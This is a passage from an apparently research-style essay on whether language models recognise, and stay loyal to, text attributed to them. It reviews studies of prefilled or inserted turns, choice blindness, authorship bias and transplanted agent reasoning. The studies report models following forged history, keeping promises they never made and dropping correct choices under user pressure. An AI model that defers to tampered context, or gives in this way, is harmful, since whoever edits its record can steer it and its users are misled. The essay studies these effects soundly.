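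In OLMo 3, the gap appeared after the first stage of post-training, but only for text under the assistant label. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, the gap also appeared without the label. A model may therefore recognise its own writing even in a user's message. "Recognise" could be too strong, though, since a model's own text consists of tokens to which it assigned high probability, and unsurprising text lowers entropy in pretrained models too. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that Llama uses a different internal mechanism when someone asks it directly whether its answer was prefilled.

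Wang and colleagues studied how models respond to text inserted into their earlier turns. In one test, they gave a model that preferred indie games a history in which it had praised blockbusters, then asked for its final answer. Across three ways of inserting text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, and it never denied writing text that was its own. A more detailed prompt raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%.

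Whether a model noticed an insertion was almost unrelated to whether it resisted it. When the false statement was in an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still claiming the earlier message as its own. When the insertion began its current answer, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. Unusual style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, and a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it.

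This matters for the argument about self-image because the model's preference conflicted with what it had already said. A person who had publicly praised blockbusters might feel some pressure to keep doing so. Opus 4.5 often went back to indie games, which its stable preference explains better than any wish to be consistent with its earlier statements.

Models also judge authorship poorly in longer work. Wang and colleagues showed them records of agents repairing software. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify a repair as their own if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the repairs as not its own, including most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 relied partly on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident.

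### Choice blindness in people and models

People can also fail to notice when someone changes the record of their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including later reports, the figure was at most 26%.

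Many participants who were handed the face they had not chosen explained their choice by pointing to features that only that face had. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as a smile that was missing from the photograph in their hand. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the switch choice blindness.

Wu (2026) tested this on 50 people and 15 language models in *Aligning to Illusions*. The people compared two AI-written replies and failed to detect 91% of the swaps. The models chose a reply, explained their choice, and then read a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when they had preferred B. Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials.

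The models' earlier answers were still in their context, so this does not show that models know their own choices better than people do. When Wu had the models give only a letter in the first turn, with no explanation, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though it could have checked the letter in its context. Removing the explanation also increased acceptance in three other models, but six models caught nearly every false statement with or without it.

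A false record can also change what people like. Chammat and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people came to prefer the face they had been misled into thinking they chose. The free-choice artefact cannot explain this, since those people had originally chosen the other face. The result suggests that in people, too, a believable record of a choice can have the same effect as the choice itself.

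### Why the ownership tests disagree

Side by side, the ownership tests give conflicting results:

| Test | Material | What changed | Effect of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Short factual answers | Description | Gemma favoured a visible answer only when it was Gemma's own |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | Role label and some wording | Models were more confident in answers under their own label |
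| *Beyond Sycophancy* | Moral judgements | Description | Large in GPT-4o, small in GPT-5.4 |
| Khullar and colleagues | Code and other actions | Role label and description, separately | The label mattered, mostly for the model's real work, and the description hardly did |
| Cummins and colleagues | Essays about Putin | Role label and actual author | GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay either way |
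| Barkett and colleagues | Investments | Description, plus a warning about scrutiny | o4-mini gave slightly less to its own failures |
| Xiao and Yu | Dead-end searches | Description | None detected |

One explanation is that models respond to role labels but not to statements about authorship. Khullar and colleagues tested this directly and found support in code reviews. It would also explain Xiao and Yu's result. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because a description alone removed the bias in Kumaran and colleagues' test.

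The models also differ. *Beyond Sycophancy* gave several models the same task to test this, and the ones it found least responsive to authorship were older than most of the agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment. GPT-5.2's greater confidence in its own answers does not fit this explanation.

Nobody has yet tested whether the type of material explains the conflict. A short answer such as "25.3" contains no reasons, so a model can learn from it only that someone chose it, and who chose it could matter a good deal. An essay or a search record contains arguments, names and leads that can influence any reader. A researcher could test this by giving one model the same conclusion as a bare answer, a short argument and a long record of work, and varying the author of each.

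The tests also measured different things. Cummins and colleagues' result does not rule out that GPT-4o's own essays move its ratings further than a user's essays do.

### Three thought experiments

Three accounts make different predictions about how an agent responds to a record of its past actions. On the self-justification account, the agent defends what it did because a mistake would reflect badly on it. On the self-perception account, it works out what it thinks from actions it believes are its own. On the third account, plain conditioning on text, the context only makes some continuations more likely, regardless of who wrote it.

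**Two copies exchange logs.** Suppose two copies of the ZooKeeper agent disagree, with one blaming the quorum code and the other blaming the file outside that folder. The software then swaps their complete logs, including the role labels. Two engineers who swapped notebooks would still remember which diagnosis was theirs, and self-justification predicts that they would defend it. The copies cannot remember this, because they have the same weights and swapping the logs makes each copy exactly what the other was. Self-perception and plain conditioning both predict that each copy will adopt the diagnosis in its new log.

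*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to such a swap. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to navigate a small grid, collect a key and open a door. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the beginning of the reasoning from another in which the agent had moved in a different direction, and made the model choose a move immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the direction from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the direction it had taken in the original decision only 13% to 17%.

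Adding a single sentence could also change the model's decision. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a claim that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the model's first choice in only 9.6% of cases.

These results show how much a decision depends on the written reasoning, but they do not favour self-perception over plain conditioning. The transplanted text always appeared as the model's own reasoning, and it may have described a different position in the grid, so the model could have been relying on wrong facts. The results also come from one model and one grid.

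A partial exchange would distinguish the accounts better. Each copy would keep its own log and also read the other's, labelled as another agent's work. Self-justification predicts that each copy would look harder for faults in the other log than in its own. Self-perception predicts a milder preference for its own diagnosis, and plain conditioning predicts that each would favour whichever log was longer, clearer or more recent. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a GPT model usually deferred to a copy of themselves that had judged the same case without knowing the person's race or gender. However, the models asked the copy before answering, so they had no earlier answer of their own to defend.

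Suppose someone edits an agent's history to include a promise it never made, such as "I won't change the quorum code without asking you first". On the self-justification account, the agent should keep the promise only if it accepts the record as true. It might then also invent a reason for having made the promise, as people did when asked to explain choosing photographs they hadn't chosen. Self-perception predicts that the promise will have more influence if the agent seems to have volunteered it than if the user demanded it. Plain conditioning predicts that the agent will tend to keep the promise in either case, and that the same words from another agent would also influence it.

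The secret-choice experiments suggest that the agent would usually follow the record, since models almost perfectly followed a choice that the prompt had assigned to them. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that if the promise conflicted with what the model would normally do, the model might ignore it without saying that the words were not its own.

A researcher could tell the accounts apart by attributing the same promise to another agent. If the model still kept the promise, that would not necessarily show a bias. An agent that takes over a colleague's work has good reason to keep the colleague's promises, because the user may be relying on them.

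An agent might restart with only its notes, which record that the quorum code is at fault, that the agent changed it and that the test still fails. Self-justification predicts that the agent will persist longer with the quorum code if the notes read "I changed the code" than if they read "the previous agent changed the code". Self-perception predicts this too, but it also predicts a weaker effect if the notes include "the user told me to start with the quorum folder", because that gives a reason for the search other than the agent's own judgement. If plain conditioning explains the behaviour, persistence depends mainly on how much text about the quorum code survives.

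Xiao and Yu's test is the closest so far, and its result favours plain conditioning. But their summaries did not vary the reasons for the earlier searches, so they could not test whether those reasons matter, as only self-perception predicts. GPT-4o shifted less after writing essays it was ordered to write, which fits that prediction, but the wording of the order could explain the difference equally well.

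### Human features with no established counterpart

Some human causes of consistency, such as embarrassment before others, have no known equivalent in models. People who have announced a decision may stand by it to avoid looking foolish, but an audience often makes a model less likely to stand by its choice. In Wu's experiment, when users correctly stated a model's choice and then pressed it to change, the median rate of giving in across 13 models was 91.4%. If models had a counterpart to embarrassment, an agent would defend a wrong diagnosis more firmly after posting it to a reviewer than after writing the same words in a private file. In a test of this, the reviewer would have to stay silent so that the agent could not simply be agreeing or disagreeing with an opinion.

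Another possible difference is that agents may not find effort unpleasant. A long search uses computing time, and training may penalise long answers, but neither means that an agent dislikes the work. If it had something equivalent to dislike, it should value a result more after a longer search, even when it had learned the same things. Researchers would need to interpret such a result carefully. Egan and colleagues (2007) describe pigeons that preferred food from a feeder they had worked harder for. Other researchers explained this by the contrast between the work and the reward, without assuming that the pigeons were justifying their effort.

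According to dissonance theory, people also feel relief once they have changed an opinion to fit what they did. To find a counterpart in a language model, researchers would need to identify an internal state that rises when the model's record conflicts with its stated opinion and falls when the opinion changes. Blocking that state should also prevent the change.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found an effect that meets part of the first condition. When they prefilled an answer on a different topic from the one Llama had settled on, the model became less certain of its next tokens. Increasing its internal signal of surprise had the same effect. They did not test whether the uncertainty falls when the model rationalises the inserted answer, or whether it leads the model to change an opinion. Surprise at an unexpected word is also very different from discomfort about one's own conduct.
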